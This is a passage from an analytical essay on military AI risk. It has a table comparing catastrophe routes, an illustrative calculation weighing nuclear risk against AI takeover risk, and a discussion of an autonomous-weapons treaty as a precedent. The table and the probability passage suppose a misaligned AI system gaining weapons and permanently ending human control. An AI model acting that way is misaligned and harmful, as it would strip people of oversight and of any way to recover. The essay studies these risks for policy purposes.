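The table compares the main routes. Its entries are rough judgments, and "assumptions" means assumptions about what future AI will be able to do.

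| Route | Severity | Likelihood | Timing | Assumptions | Evidence | Ease of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: nuclear war | Up to billions of deaths, but extinction unlikely | Low each year, higher in a crisis | Possible now | Few | Past false alarms, wargames, tests of models | Moderate, since states can protect their own systems |
| Direct: a state kills its own people | Possibly millions of deaths | Low | Within years | Few | Drone production, cost estimates | Hard, since the government is the attacker |
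| Wars become cheaper | Usually limited, unless a war spreads | High for more small wars, low for a catastrophe | Already beginning | Few | Historical examples, small experiments | Hard, since governments want to save soldiers |
| Weaker AI safety | Up to extinction | Disputed | Years to decades | Many | Official statements, little on their effects | Hard without agreement between rivals |
| A small group seizes power | Existential only if it spreads and lasts | Low now, probably rising | When machines can replace most troops | Some | Almost none | Fairly easy in countries with strong institutions |
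| A misaligned system gains weapons | Up to extinction | Disputed | Years to decades | Most | Incidents in tests, none that settle the question | Fairly easy at first, by keeping general AI systems out of command |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons deserve more attention because the danger "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" than superintelligent AI does. The same is true of a false nuclear warning, because all the necessary technology already exists.

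But a route that requires fewer assumptions about technology isn't necessarily more likely. The nuclear route also requires political conditions, such as a leader who decides to launch, and leaders have avoided that since 1945. The argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024, because AI has advanced so quickly that the indirect routes now require less progress beyond existing systems.

The indirect routes may matter more because their outcomes could be more severe. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas an AI system that took control might leave people no way to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that military AI has a 5% chance of directly causing a global catastrophe over 50 years, and that one in 100 such catastrophes is existential. The direct route then carries a 0.05% risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of an AI takeover that permanently ends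 human control is 10%, and that military competition raises it to 11%. That added percentage point is 20 times the direct risk.

If the other numbers stayed the same, the direct route would carry more existential risk only if the original chance of takeover were below 0.5%. People who think takeover is that unlikely should therefore worry more about nuclear war than about the race. The race should be the greater concern for those who put the chance at several per cent and believe that military competition raises it.

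For global catastrophes in general, the direct route is the larger risk on the same numbers, at 5% against one percentage point for the indirect routes. So a government that wants to prevent millions of deaths in the next decade and a donor who cares mainly about humanity's survival could accept the same estimates and still choose different priorities.

People worried about either the direct or the indirect routes would often support the same measures, because the routes share causes. Kempkey and colleagues identify five factors that recur in their analysis: the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of international norms. Realistic testing of a command system, for example, could reveal both a simple fault that might start a war and an early sign of misalignment.

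### Would a treaty on autonomous weapons set a precedent?

Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons value it partly as practice. If governments can agree that people must make certain decisions about killing, they may find it easier to agree later on limits for much more powerful AI. Diplomats would have worked out definitions, officials would know their counterparts, and rivals would know what each will let the other inspect.

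Nuclear arms control gives this some support. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban did little to shrink their arsenals, but by 1968 the same three governments had helped negotiate the much more ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first agreement may have helped the second, or the Cuban Missile Crisis may have frightened the governments into both.

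Other countries could also detect violations of the 1963 ban. Autonomous weapons are harder to monitor because they are cheap and their autonomy is in the software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the spread of these weapons is inevitable and advise governments against trying to restrict AI hardware and software to stop it. Training the most advanced AI models, by contrast, takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than drones. Governments might therefore be able to control advanced AI even if they fail to control drones, and diplomats may learn little from a drone treaty about inspecting data centres.

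The talks planned for 2027 and 2028 could also set a bad precedent. If they end in a text that the major military powers ignore, officials may conclude that agreements on AI don't work. Governments that want a good precedent could start with something narrower, such as the 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and try to turn it into a binding agreement that other nuclear powers could join.
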